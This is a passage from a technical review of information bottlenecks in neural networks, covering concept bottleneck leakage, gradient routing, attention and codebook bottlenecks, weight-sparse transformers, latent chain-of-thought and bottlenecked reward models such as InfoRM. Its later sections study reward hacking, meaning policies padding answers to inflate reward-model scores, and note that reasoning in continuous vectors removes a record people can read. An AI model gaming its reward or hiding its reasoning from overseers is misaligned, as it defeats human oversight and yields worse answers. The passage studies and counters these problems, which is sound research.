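Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same features to assign the grade. Correcting two concepts per X-ray lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, since its label predictor was trained on true concept values. But a joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true values, which suggests that its label predictor had relied on information in the predicted concept values other than the concepts themselves.

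Training a model to predict concepts can also make it rely less on a shortcut, such as the background of an image. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, then changed the pairing for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 percent of the test images, and the joint model misclassified 48.2 percent. Several species share each concept, so each concept appears with several backgrounds during training and doesn't predict any of them well.

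### How a concept score leaks

Suppose a model has to distinguish four equally common animals, and its only concept is "has wings". The true answer carries 1 bit and can't separate an eagle from a sparrow. But the layer outputs a score between 0 and 1, and training could produce these:

| Animal | Has wings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle | yes | 0.74 |
| Sparrow | yes | 0.71 |
| Cat | no | 0.29 |
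| Dog | no | 0.26 |

Every score is correct when rounded to 0 or 1. But the label predictor receives the unrounded score and can identify all four animals from it, so the score carries 2 bits, one of which is leakage.

The concept loss barely penalizes this. If both birds scored 0.725, their average concept loss would be 0.3216 nats, and with scores of 0.74 and 0.71 it is 0.3218. The difference in scores can lower the label loss for birds by 0.69 nats. Pushing the scores closer to 1 doesn't help much either. In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint classifiers, the label predictor receives the raw value from which the score is computed, and scores of 0.997 and 0.999 still correspond to clearly different raw values, 5.8 and 6.9.

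Leakage also interferes with people's corrections to concept scores. Suppose the label predictor outputs "eagle" whenever the wings score is above 0.725. If a person sets a sparrow's score to 1 to confirm that it has wings, this changes a correct prediction to "eagle".

A concept loss rewards a part for containing its concept but doesn't limit what else the part contains. The packed number 0.abc from the three-bit example would fully satisfy the loss for concept *a*, even though it also contains *b* and *c*.

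### Penalizing what a part holds beyond its concept

This is the complaint of Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models add noise to each part of the code and a third term to the loss:

L = label loss + β · (concept losses) + γ · Σ average KL(p(zⱼ|x) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ))

Here p(zⱼ|x) is the noisy part that the encoder produces for an input, and q(zⱼ|cⱼ) is a reference distribution that depends only on the true concept. For a yes/no concept, the reference is a Gaussian with variance 1, centered on 3 if the concept is present and on −3 if it is absent. The encoder's noise has the same variance, so the penalty for each part is half the squared distance between the encoder's output and its assigned center.

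The average penalty is an upper bound on I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information that a part gives about the input once the concept is known. It is the variational penalty with the concept as side information, so a part can encode its concept without being penalized, as the designer intends.

Under this penalty, the encoder could signal the type of bird by outputting 4 for eagles and 2 for sparrows. The penalty would be γ times half a nat, and because of the noise, the signal would convey only about 0.34 nats about the type of bird. A signal of this size is therefore worthwhile only if γ is below roughly 0.67.

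Almudévar and colleagues deliberately trained their models with incomplete concept lists. They used 20 of the 85 attributes for AwA2, a set of animal photographs, and 12 of the 27 attribute groups for CUB. They then measured leakage, which is how much of the uncertainty about a withheld attribute the code removed beyond what the true concepts already removed. The table shows label accuracy and the average leakage over withheld attributes relevant to the label. "Weak" and "strong" refer to the lowest and highest γ.

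| | Leakage, no penalty | Leakage, weak | Leakage, strong | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, weak | Accuracy, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

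The strong penalty removed all measurable leakage on MPI3D and Shapes3D, but only about a twentieth of it on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is still difficult to remove completely for more varied images.

The leakage measure also misses some leaked information. On Shapes3D, the label is the object's shape, which wasn't on the concept list, and models restricted to the concepts got it right only about 30 percent of the time. The model with the weak penalty was right every time, so its code must have contained the shape. Its measured leakage was only 2.5 percent because the measure covered the colors of the floor and walls, not the shape.

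Details that don't help predict the label were easier to remove. Without the penalty, knowing the code reduced uncertainty about the vertical position in MPI3D by 7.4 percent and about the orientation in Shapes3D by 20.6 percent. With the penalty, both reductions fell to zero at every strength. Concept accuracy on each dataset was at most 0.5 percentage points below that of the unpenalized model.

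In tests, an ordinary concept bottleneck model sometimes made more errors after people replaced several of its predictions with the true values. To correct a concept in such a model, the experimenter sets its raw value to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values, which may also carry leaked information. A minimal model has a natural value to insert, 3 or −3. At weak and medium penalties, minimal models gained the most from corrections on CIFAR-10 and CUB. On AwA2, where little information had leaked, all the methods performed almost equally.

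A simpler repair is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor, which would erase the difference between 0.71 and 0.74. Almudévar and colleagues found that models with a bottleneck at this later point benefited more reliably from corrections. But the scores before the bottleneck leaked about as much as those in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, so they could still mislead anyone inspecting them.

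### Penalizing information between input and concepts

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, put a price on everything the concept layer carries. If Z is that layer and H is the layer before it, they maximize

I(H;Z) + I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)

Training uses the concept and label losses in place of the first two terms. One version of the method estimates I(X;Z) directly, and another replaces it with a bound based on the entropy of the concept predictions.

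This objective penalizes information about the concepts as well as leakage, and it rewards any leakage that helps predict the label. In the animal example, the extra bit that separates eagles from sparrows reduces the label loss by 1 bit. At β = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, it adds half a bit to the penalty. An exact version of the objective would therefore favor keeping the leak, whereas Almudévar and colleagues' penalty would remove it at a sufficiently high γ.

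The method still lowered measured leakage. The table shows results on CUB for a jointly trained model with unrounded scores. The impurity score rises when parts of the code reveal more about each other's concepts than the true concepts reveal about one another.

| | No penalty | Direct estimate | Entropy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 70.8% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Concept accuracy | 95.6% | 95.8% | 96.1% |
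| Impurity, all concepts | 4.69 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Impurity, most predictive half removed | 16.29 | 13.23 | 13.26 |
| Average accuracy during corrections | 54.4% | 64.6% | 65.6% |

The penalty was less effective when leakage was worse. With the full list of concepts, it cut impurity by more than half. When the researchers removed the half of the concepts that best predicted the species, impurity without the penalty more than tripled, and the penalty reduced it by only about a fifth.

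Galliamov and colleagues report that the penalized model's accuracy rose steadily as they corrected more groups of concepts, while the unpenalized model's dipped partway through. But a curve that starts at 72.7 percent and only rises can't have the 65.6 percent average shown in the last row, so the correction experiment may have used differently trained models.

On aPY, a dataset of photographs of varied objects, accuracy rose from 79.7 to as much as 86.0 percent, close to the 86.6 percent of a network without concepts. On CUB, a network without concepts reached 91.9 percent, far above any of the concept models. According to the paper's abstract, the penalized models "consistently outperform" the originals, but on AwA2 accuracy drops in 7 of the 14 comparisons, usually by less than a percentage point.

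It isn't clear that compression causes the gains. Galliamov and colleagues estimated that some ordinary concept bottleneck models carried less information about the input than the penalized versions did. They explain this by saying that ordinary models compress too much and lose useful features. Their test of six values of β was also inconclusive, so there is no evidence that a stronger penalty on information reduces leakage.

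### When the concept list is incomplete

If the label depends on something that the list of concepts leaves out, the model must either leak it through the named parts or lose accuracy. The drop from 99.9 to 24.9 percent on MPI3D is an extreme case. Another option is to give the missing information its own route. Koh and colleagues considered a direct connection from the input to the label predictor, but warned that it might recompute a concept that a person had just corrected. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a part to the representation for relevant information that no named concept covers, so that each named part can encode only its own concept.

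Language models need such a route even more, because no list of concepts covers everything that helps to predict text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from the company Guide Labs, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer just before its output. The layer splits the model's final hidden vector h into three parts:

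h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of the vectors for more than 33,000 named concepts. The second, u, is a weighted sum of the vectors for about three times as many concepts, which the model learns without names. The remainder, ε, is whatever these two sums do not reproduce.

The remainder ensures that the three parts always add up to the original vector. Each token's score is a linear function of h, so it divides exactly into contributions from the individual concepts and the remainder. In normal use, the layer therefore constrains how the model's final vector is divided but doesn't limit the information that passes through it.

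Training encouraged the model to use the named concepts. An automatic annotator labeled over a trillion tokens of text, in passages typically 150 to 256 tokens long, and the concept loss trained the model to predict each passage's labels. During training, the researchers often replaced the predicted named part with one computed from these labels, which made leakage through the concept weights less useful. They also randomly dropped the remainder and penalized correlation between the named and unnamed parts. This penalty detects only linear dependence, so the two parts could still share information nonlinearly.

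The passage labels don't identify which token expresses a concept. The model combines its token-level probabilities into the probability that the concept occurs at least once in the passage. If a hundred tokens each have a probability of 0.03, the combined probability is 0.95, so the loss can be low even if the model hasn't located the concept anywhere.

Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer supplies 87.6 percent of the contributions to the model's predictions, and the remainder supplies the rest. This figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it doesn't measure how much the predictions depend on concepts a person can read. It also adds up absolute values. If the named concepts contributed 10 to a token's score, the unnamed concepts −10 and the remainder 1, the concepts would account for 95 percent by this measure, even though the whole net score came from the remainder.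 The researchers considered removing the remainder but kept it because removing it reduced capability too much in tests at 1 billion parameters.

### What named concepts cost a language model

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of the averages for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This comparison can't isolate the concept layer's effect on the score, because the models also differ in their data and architecture. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens, while most language models learn to predict the next token.

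Madsen and colleagues isolated the layer's effect by training models with and without it across a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that it adds a small offset that stays fixed as scale increases. In their fits, loss fell slightly faster with computation when the layer was present (an exponent of −0.070 compared with −0.060 for next-token models). They suspect this is partly an artifact of the smallest models, since the layer makes up about 89 percent of the parameters at 10 million and only 4 percent at 8 billion. The results are evidence against a penalty that grows with scale, but the exact penalty at large sizes remains uncertain.

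During the 8-billion-parameter run, the measured dependence between named and unnamed concepts stayed low for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the final third, meaning the two became less separated. The researchers attribute the rise to two schedules that coincided, one that masked the text more heavily and one that substituted correct concepts less often.

They also tested whether a person could steer the pretrained model by adding a concept's vector to its hidden layers. On scales from 0 to 2, another language model rated the presence of the concept at 1.07, compared with 0.91 when the researchers described the concept in the prompt. Text quality was 0.97, compared with 1.59 for prompting. Some concepts, mostly less frequent ones, never became active at any strength. The model had never encountered such additions in pretraining, so the next stage of training included a phase for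 steering.

### Choosing where a network learns

Concept models control what a part contains through its predictions or its capacity. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) instead lets the designer choose which region of the network should learn from each kind of data and block the corresponding updates everywhere else. The network computes its output as usual. During backpropagation, gradient routing multiplies the gradients, which determine how each weight changes, by a mask that is usually 1 where learning is allowed and 0 where it is not.

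Suppose a network outputs (a + b)x, where the weight a belongs to region A and b to region B. Both weights start at zero, and examples on one topic require an output of 2x. Ordinary training raises the weights equally, to a = b = 1, so deleting region A removes half of what the network learned. If a mask blocks updates to b on these examples, training ends with a = 2 and b = 0, so deleting region A removes all of what the network learned from them.

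The mask requires labels for which examples concern the topic, but some labels can be missing. If a tenth of the examples are unlabeled and update both regions, training ends with a ≈ 1.82 and b ≈ 0.18. Region A learns faster because it receives every update, which leaves less error for region B to correct. Deleting A still removes about 91 percent of what the network learned.

Unlike a concept loss, routing doesn't give the region's individual numbers a meaning, and it doesn't limit what either region can carry. Region B still processes inputs on the topic, and features it learned from other data may respond to them. A probe could therefore detect the topic in region B even if no example on that topic had changed region B's weights.

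## Limiting information flow inside transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image models, divide their input into positions, one for each token of a text or each small patch of an image. Each position has its own vector, called the residual stream because every layer adds to it instead of replacing it. At each position, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block computes what to add using only that position's vector. An attention block has several heads, each of which adds a weighted average of information from other positions and usually the same one.

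Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information between positions. Without it, changing one patch of an image couldn't affect the vector of any other patch. A designer can therefore limit this flow at the attention heads without changing the rest of the network.

### A price on attention

In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) placed a noisy bottleneck on every head of a small image classifier. The network had 12 attention blocks with 3 heads each, so it needed 36 bottlenecks. For each patch, a small encoder turns the head's output into a noisy code, as in a VAE, and a small decoder turns the code into an update for the residual stream. The training loss is

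L = classification loss + β · Σ KL

where the sum runs over all heads and patches. Each KL term is the variational bound from VIB, so it is at least the information that the code carries about the head's output. The charge also covers information that a patch gets from itself, so it overstates the communication between patches.

To classify an image, the network averages the final vectors of its patches and applies a linear layer. Without attention, it therefore computes class scores for each patch separately and averages them. This network reached 69.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Communication between patches added 9 percentage points, since an unmodified network reached 78.2 percent.

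A total of about 1 nat for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points, and about 1 nat per patch added roughly 2 more. Over much of the range, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the KL divergence, so each further point required multiplying the KL divergence by a roughly constant factor. Even at β = 0, the bottlenecked network remained up to about a point below the unmodified one, which suggests that the added encoders and decoders slightly reduce accuracy themselves.

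Raising the price silenced whole heads:

| β | Active heads out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 |

Murphy counts a head as active if its charge exceeds 0.01 nats for at least one patch in the validation images. At β = 10, the one head still active sent most patches the same uninformative update, and 99 percent of its updates had a charge of less than half a nat.

An ordinary VIB classifier would learn an empty code at any penalty weight above 1. But in this network, every patch already reaches the classifier through its own residual stream, so a message can help by changing how the network uses information it already has. One bit that changes how the network processes many other bits can lower the loss by more than one bit.

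### What the first active head transmits

The last head to remain active was in the final block, and its code used a single dimension, so each message was one positive or negative number. When Murphy looked at the patches whose messages carried the most information, the patches with negative values tended to belong to repeated patterns. Three networks trained at β = 10 from different random starting weights all had an active head of this kind, and the messages from these heads carried largely the same information.

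To test this interpretation, Murphy chose a random patch in each of 1,024 images and pasted copies of it elsewhere in the image. The original patch stayed the same, but the head's message to it became progressively more negative with 4, 16 and 64 copies. A similar head in a network trained at β = 4 responded the same way. Another head in that network showed no systematic change, so pasting patches into an image doesn't disturb every head.

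With 64 copies, one patch fills about a third of the image, which also makes the image less varied. Pasting copies of an unrelated patch would show whether the head responds to this reduced variety instead. The attention maps favor the original interpretation, since the head's attention concentrated on the copies.

The experiments cover one small architecture and 100 classes, and another dataset might favor a different first message. Every value of β requires training a new network. The method is also least informative when attention contributes most. At β = 1, few of the 14 active heads closely matched any of the four active at β = 4. At β = 0.01, all 36 heads were active and most patches received informative updates. Murphy acknowledges a wide gap between the few interpretable messages and the dense communication in networks that approach full accuracy.

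### Codebooks in language models

A designer can also directly restrict the form of a network's vectors. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) replaces the output of each attention head or MLP block in a language model with the sum of k vectors from a learned codebook. The network selects the k entries closest in direction to the original output. Each selected entry has a weight of 1, so only the choice of entries carries information, and the capacity in bits is log₂ of the number of possible choices.

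Choosing one of 10,000 entries carries up to 14 bits, choosing 8 carries up to 91, and choosing 100 carries up to 804. An ordinary vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 16,384 bits. The largest model had 410 million parameters and 16 heads per layer. With 8 entries chosen per head (k = 8), the heads in one layer could together write at most 1,456 bits per token. The residual stream had no such limit and accumulated the contributions of all 24 layers.

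Tamkin and colleagues inserted the codebooks into trained models and then trained the whole network further on next-token prediction. They added a reconstruction loss that pulled the selected entries toward the original output, mainly to stop the entries from growing without limit. When they instead froze the model and trained only the codebooks to reconstruct its activations, accuracy on Wikipedia text was 28.4 percent, compared with about 46 percent under the full method.

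The table gives next-token accuracy on the same text:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebook | 50.5% |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 64 | 48.4% |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 8 | 46.7% |
| Codebooks on MLP blocks, k = 100 | 42.5% |
| 160 million parameters, no codebook | 46.8% |

The k = 8 codebooks therefore cost about as much accuracy as switching to a model less than half the size.

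Individual entries often corresponded to recognizable topics. Activating the football entries raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5 to 95 percent. In an artificial language generated by a machine with 100 states, single entries identified a state with 97.1 percent precision, compared with 70.5 percent for the best single neurons. Replacing one state's entries with another's made the model continue as if the machine were in the second state.

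The model in that experiment used one entry per codebook in both its attention heads and its MLP blocks. Of the transitions it generated, 63.7 percent were valid, compared with 96.8 percent for the unrestricted model. With 128 entries at a time, 95.8 percent were valid, but a code with so many entries is harder to interpret.

### The ParityTransformer

A large codebook takes a lot of memory and computation because the network has to store every entry and compare each vector with all of them. In a 24-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters, ordinary codebooks with tens of thousands of entries per layer would raise the parameter count to 4.5 billion. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, avoid storing the entries by computing each entry's vector from its index number. They call the resulting model a ParityTransformer.

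Each of the vector's d coordinates has a fixed mask that selects some of the index's binary digits. The coordinate is +1/√d if an even number of the selected digits are ones, and −1/√d otherwise. For index 5, or 101 in binary, a mask that selects the first and third digits gives +1/√d because both are ones, while a mask that selects the first two gives −1/√d because only one of them is.

If two of these vectors differ in sign in D of their d coordinates, their overlap is 1 − 2D/d, which is zero when exactly half the signs differ. Mack and colleagues took their masks from the theory of error-correcting codes, a construction they say the language model Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. It guarantees that no two entries overlap by more than 2/√d + 1/d, or about 0.04 for a vector of 2,048 numbers. This limits the interference between any two features in superposition, although many small overlaps can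 still add up.

To avoid comparing each vector with every entry, the network also selects candidates in stages. It first picks the 16 coordinates with the largest absolute values. Each coordinate has a fixed list of related entries, and the network scores only the entries on the selected coordinates' lists to choose 32 more. In a version with a third stage, each list has 256 entries, so the second stage scores at most 4,096 of 32,768 candidates.

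This bottleneck sits before every MLP block, which receives only the weighted sum of the selected entries. Mack and colleagues argue that this leaves no hidden channel into the MLP. But the weights are unrounded, so the bottleneck restricts the code's form without setting a fixed limit on its rate. Positive and negative weights on the same entry usually corresponded to unrelated concepts, so the researchers counted them as separate features. The exact size of a weight could carry more information, as unrounded scores do in concept bottleneck models.

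Attention also still reads the unrestricted residual stream. Putting the bottleneck before attention gave a similar loss in early experiments but made the features harder to interpret.

Mack and colleagues trained models of 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters and compared them with ordinary models that reached nearly the same loss:

| | 203 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens, ordinary model | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
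| Training tokens, ParityTransformer | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Time per token, relative to ordinary model | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Total training cost, relative to ordinary model | about 14 | about 8 |

The figures are for two-stage versions. The falling ratio is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are tiny by current standards.

The interpretability tests compared the ParityTransformer with an ordinary model that had sparse autoencoders trained on it afterward. Probes limited to a few features scored slightly higher on the ParityTransformer (0.802) than on two kinds of sparse autoencoder (0.786 and 0.769). The ParityTransformer also showed almost no absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific feature covers them. On three small tasks, such as predicting a pronoun, changing the model's answer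 took fewer edits to its features.

It scored lower on automatic interpretability, which measures how well a language model can describe when a feature is active (0.796 compared with 0.859 and 0.891). Steering worked better than in the ordinary model, but the effects were small. On a scale from 0 to 2, the highest average score for the presence of the intended concept was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary model.

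Most of these tests used a version of the 1.3-billion-parameter model with two additional losses, one of them for reconstructing the bottleneck's input. As with the codebooks, the main objective was predicting the next token, but adding the reconstruction loss had improved automatic interpretability. This version's prediction loss was slightly worse than the ordinary model's, at 2.842 compared with 2.828.

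### Restricting connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections between neurons instead. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit during training until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with few connections can't easily combine many features or spread one feature over many neurons. The models also had a mild limit on activations, with 1 in 4 nonzero, so the experiments don't fully isolate the effect of sparse connections.

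They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other component was fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar training loss.

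The quotation-mark circuit needs 9 connections. One neuron is active on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. These components have only 41 connections in total, so someone could plausibly trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

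Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict when a model would fail. The model decided how many brackets should close a list by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. This average should become too weak in a long list, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Having few connections doesn't guarantee a low information rate, because each neuron's output is still an unrounded number. Gao and colleagues found that some features carry information in how strongly they activate as well as whether they activate, and that concepts in more complex tasks still spread over several neurons. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

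Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and the researchers consider them unlikely ever to approach ordinary efficiency. The ParityTransformer's factor of 8 to 14 is much lower, but the two estimates come from different data and model sizes. Making a weight-sparse model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its interpretability, but doing this beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

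### Text as a channel between steps

When a language model writes out its reasoning, the text acts as a bottleneck. At each step, the last layer produces a vector, the model uses it to choose one token, and that token becomes the next input. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits.

Attention lets later positions read the intermediate vectors of earlier ones, so information can pass between steps without appearing in the text. But a head can read only what the layers before it have computed. A result that first appears in the last layer can therefore return to the first layer only through the chosen token.

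A narrow channel can be enough if the model uses it many times. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) draws on a proof by Schnabel and colleagues about a simplified model of transformers with limited internal communication. In that model, a constant bandwidth is enough for any problem that a computer can solve, given enough reasoning tokens. For example, to find out whether a string of 1,000 bits contains an odd number of ones, a model can write "odd" or "even" after each bit, so that each step only has to combine the last answer with the next bit.

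Another option is to remove the limit. In Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model feeds its last vector directly into the next step without choosing a token. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that such a vector doesn't commit the model to one word, so it could represent several possible next steps at once. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) describes a proof that this can help a two-layer transformer determine whether one point in a network of n points is reachable from another. With continuous vectors, the transformer needs a number of steps proportional to n, compared with n² for the discrete-token construction.

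In principle, the advantage in capacity requires very little precision. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which compresses the output of software tools into vectors for a language model to read, calculates that a vector can carry more than a token if

d log₂ B > log₂ V

where d is the number of usable coordinates, B is the number of distinguishable values in each, and V is the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 128,000, 17 coordinates with two values each are enough. As with text stored in a single vector, the networks that write and read the vectors set the practical limit.

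*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) replaced the several tokens needed to write an intermediate number with one vector. The model kept most of its ability to solve arithmetic problems but did worse on tasks where the vectors had to store larger numbers. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* got its best results by training with continuous vectors and then letting the model reason in ordinary tokens. It also observes that Coconut's benefits seem confined to a benchmark designed for the purpose, and that the compute needed for training has limited the method to six continuous steps.

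Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) investigated why the extra capacity often goes unused in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*. They trained GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, to solve school mathematics problems using continuous reasoning steps. When the loss depended only on the final answer, the model did no better than one without reasoning steps. The training signal reached mainly the first step and was weak for the other five, so training did little to make the model put useful information in them.

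Training improved when Chen and colleagues gradually replaced written reasoning steps with vectors and kept training the model to write the remaining steps. Training a separate decoder to recover each written step from its vector also helped. Forcing each vector to lie close to a fixed embedding of the step worked less well because it reduced the variety of information the vectors could hold.

They then froze the models and trained a shared decoder to recover the reasoning steps from their vectors. Models whose vectors allowed better recovery also solved more problems. This result is a correlation. The measure also counts only information that appears in the written steps, so it would miss what supposedly makes vectors better than text, such as holding several possible next steps at once.

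*Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out that removing the token limit also removes a record that people can read. A decoder like the one Chen and colleagues trained could restore part of that record, but like any probe, it couldn't show that a vector contains nothing else.

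## Bottlenecks in reward models and reinforcement learning

To turn a language model into an assistant, developers usually train it further on human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that fits their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, people are equally likely to choose either one, and if answer A scores 1.39 higher, they choose it 80 percent of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant, called the policy, writes new answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

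Each choice between two answers provides at most 1 bit of information and doesn't include the reason for the choice. Most of what a reward model could encode about an answer is therefore unnecessary to predict the choice, which makes a bottleneck seem useful.

### Shortcuts in preference data

People tend to prefer thorough answers, which tend to be long. A reward model can fit many of their choices by rewarding length, and a policy can then raise its score by padding its answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones, and that RLHF turns a slight skew in the data into a large one. Researchers call it reward hacking or over-optimization when the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

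Formatting can also serve as a shortcut. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined preference data that pair answers from two language models. A simple classifier that used only style features such as bold text, excluding length, told the two models' answers apart with a score of 83 percent for one pair of models and 100 percent for another, where chance is 50 percent. Reward model benchmarks contain similar cues. In one part of RewardBench2, *UNMASK* (2026) found that nine of the ten features that best predicted the preferred answer concerned form, mainly length and formatting, rather than particular words.

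Reward models should retain some information about length, because some prompts call for a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two ways of reducing the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore sets the narrower standard that length alone should never make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a correct one.

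### InfoRM

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put a variational bottleneck inside a reward model. A language model reads the prompt and one answer. A linear layer turns its final hidden vector into the means and noise levels of a code with 128 dimensions, and a small network computes the score from the noisy code. The loss for a pair of answers is

L = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) + β · (KL for the chosen answer + KL for the rejected answer)

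The stated penalty is on irrelevant information, I(X;Z|Y), but the training objective uses a bound on I(X;Z), which also penalizes relevant information. The two quantities differ by I(Z;Y), which is at most 1 bit per pair.

The best setting was β = 0.1, which is strict. If the code carries no information, the reward model gives every pair even odds, for a loss of 0.69 nats. An informative code lowers the total loss only if the KL terms for the two answers add up to less than 6.9 nats on average. That is about 5 bits per answer, enough to sort answers into 32 equally common kinds.

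InfoRM was first tested in a simulation where a larger reward model replaced the human annotators and a quarter of its labels were flipped. With an ordinary reward model, the score it gave the policy kept rising while the simulated annotator's rating fell. With InfoRM, both kept rising.

They then used real preference data and a policy with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 compare the answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won and lost (the rest were ties). In the second row, the opponent has a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting from its original behavior.

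| Opponent's reward model | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | General instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Ordinary, with drift penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |

The bottleneck hardly changed accuracy on new pairs from the training datasets (73.7 percent compared with 73.6 on helpfulness). On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers that differs from the training data, accuracy rose from 40.6 to 46.9 percent. This is what one would expect if the bottleneck removes features that fit the training pairs only by chance.

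Miao and colleagues also claim that the bottleneck filters out length, citing the much shorter answers that policies trained with InfoRM wrote on a dozen datasets. But the answers could be shorter because of less repetition or less over-optimization in general. One could test the claim directly by padding an answer without changing its content and checking whether the reward model's score rises. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses this kind of test for several such traits.

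### Over-optimized answers as outliers

The code can also help detect over-optimization. Miao and colleagues plotted the codes of answers from before and after RLHF. On all 16 datasets they tried, the codes of answers that GPT-4 judged over-optimized mostly lay far from those from before RLHF. Outliers in the hidden vectors of an ordinary reward model were not a reliable sign of over-optimization.

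The Cluster Separation Index turns this into a warning signal. It groups the new answers into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest old answer, multiplies by the number of answers in the cluster, and adds up the results. For example, a cluster of 90 answers at a distance of 0.1 and a cluster of 10 at a distance of 5 give an index of 9 + 50 = 59, mostly from the small distant cluster. During RLHF with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700. A stopping rule based on the index ends training when it changes by more than ten times its average earlier change.

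A follow-up by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaces this distance with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to how much the old answers vary in that direction. A shift of 0.5 counts as 5 in a direction where the spread is 0.1, and as 0.5 where the spread is 1. The follow-up also subtracts a multiple of this distance from the reward, which penalizes the policy for producing outliers.

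The outlier penalty was needed because some reward hacking remained on harmlessness prompts. On those prompts, InfoRM alone did not always beat an ordinary reward model with the drift penalty. It won 25.1 percent of comparisons and lost 27.3 percent with Llama3-8B, and won 29.7 percent and lost 37.8 percent with Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the outlier penalty improved the Llama3-8B result to 42.1 percent won and 18.8 percent lost.

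GPT-4 checked for fairly crude failures, such as needless refusals, answers that missed the question, and repetitive text. Subtler reward hacking might not produce outliers. If a moderately padded answer gets the same code as a thorough one, the code can't reveal the padding.

### What compression removed

Liu and Shukla, in *Compression at a Cost*, a study presented at ICML 2026, looked inside reward models of this kind. They trained them on safety-oriented preference data with different values of β, then trained sparse autoencoders on the representations just before and just after the bottleneck. This let them follow which recognizable features survived. (Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, had already used sparse autoencoders to interpret and improve reward models.)

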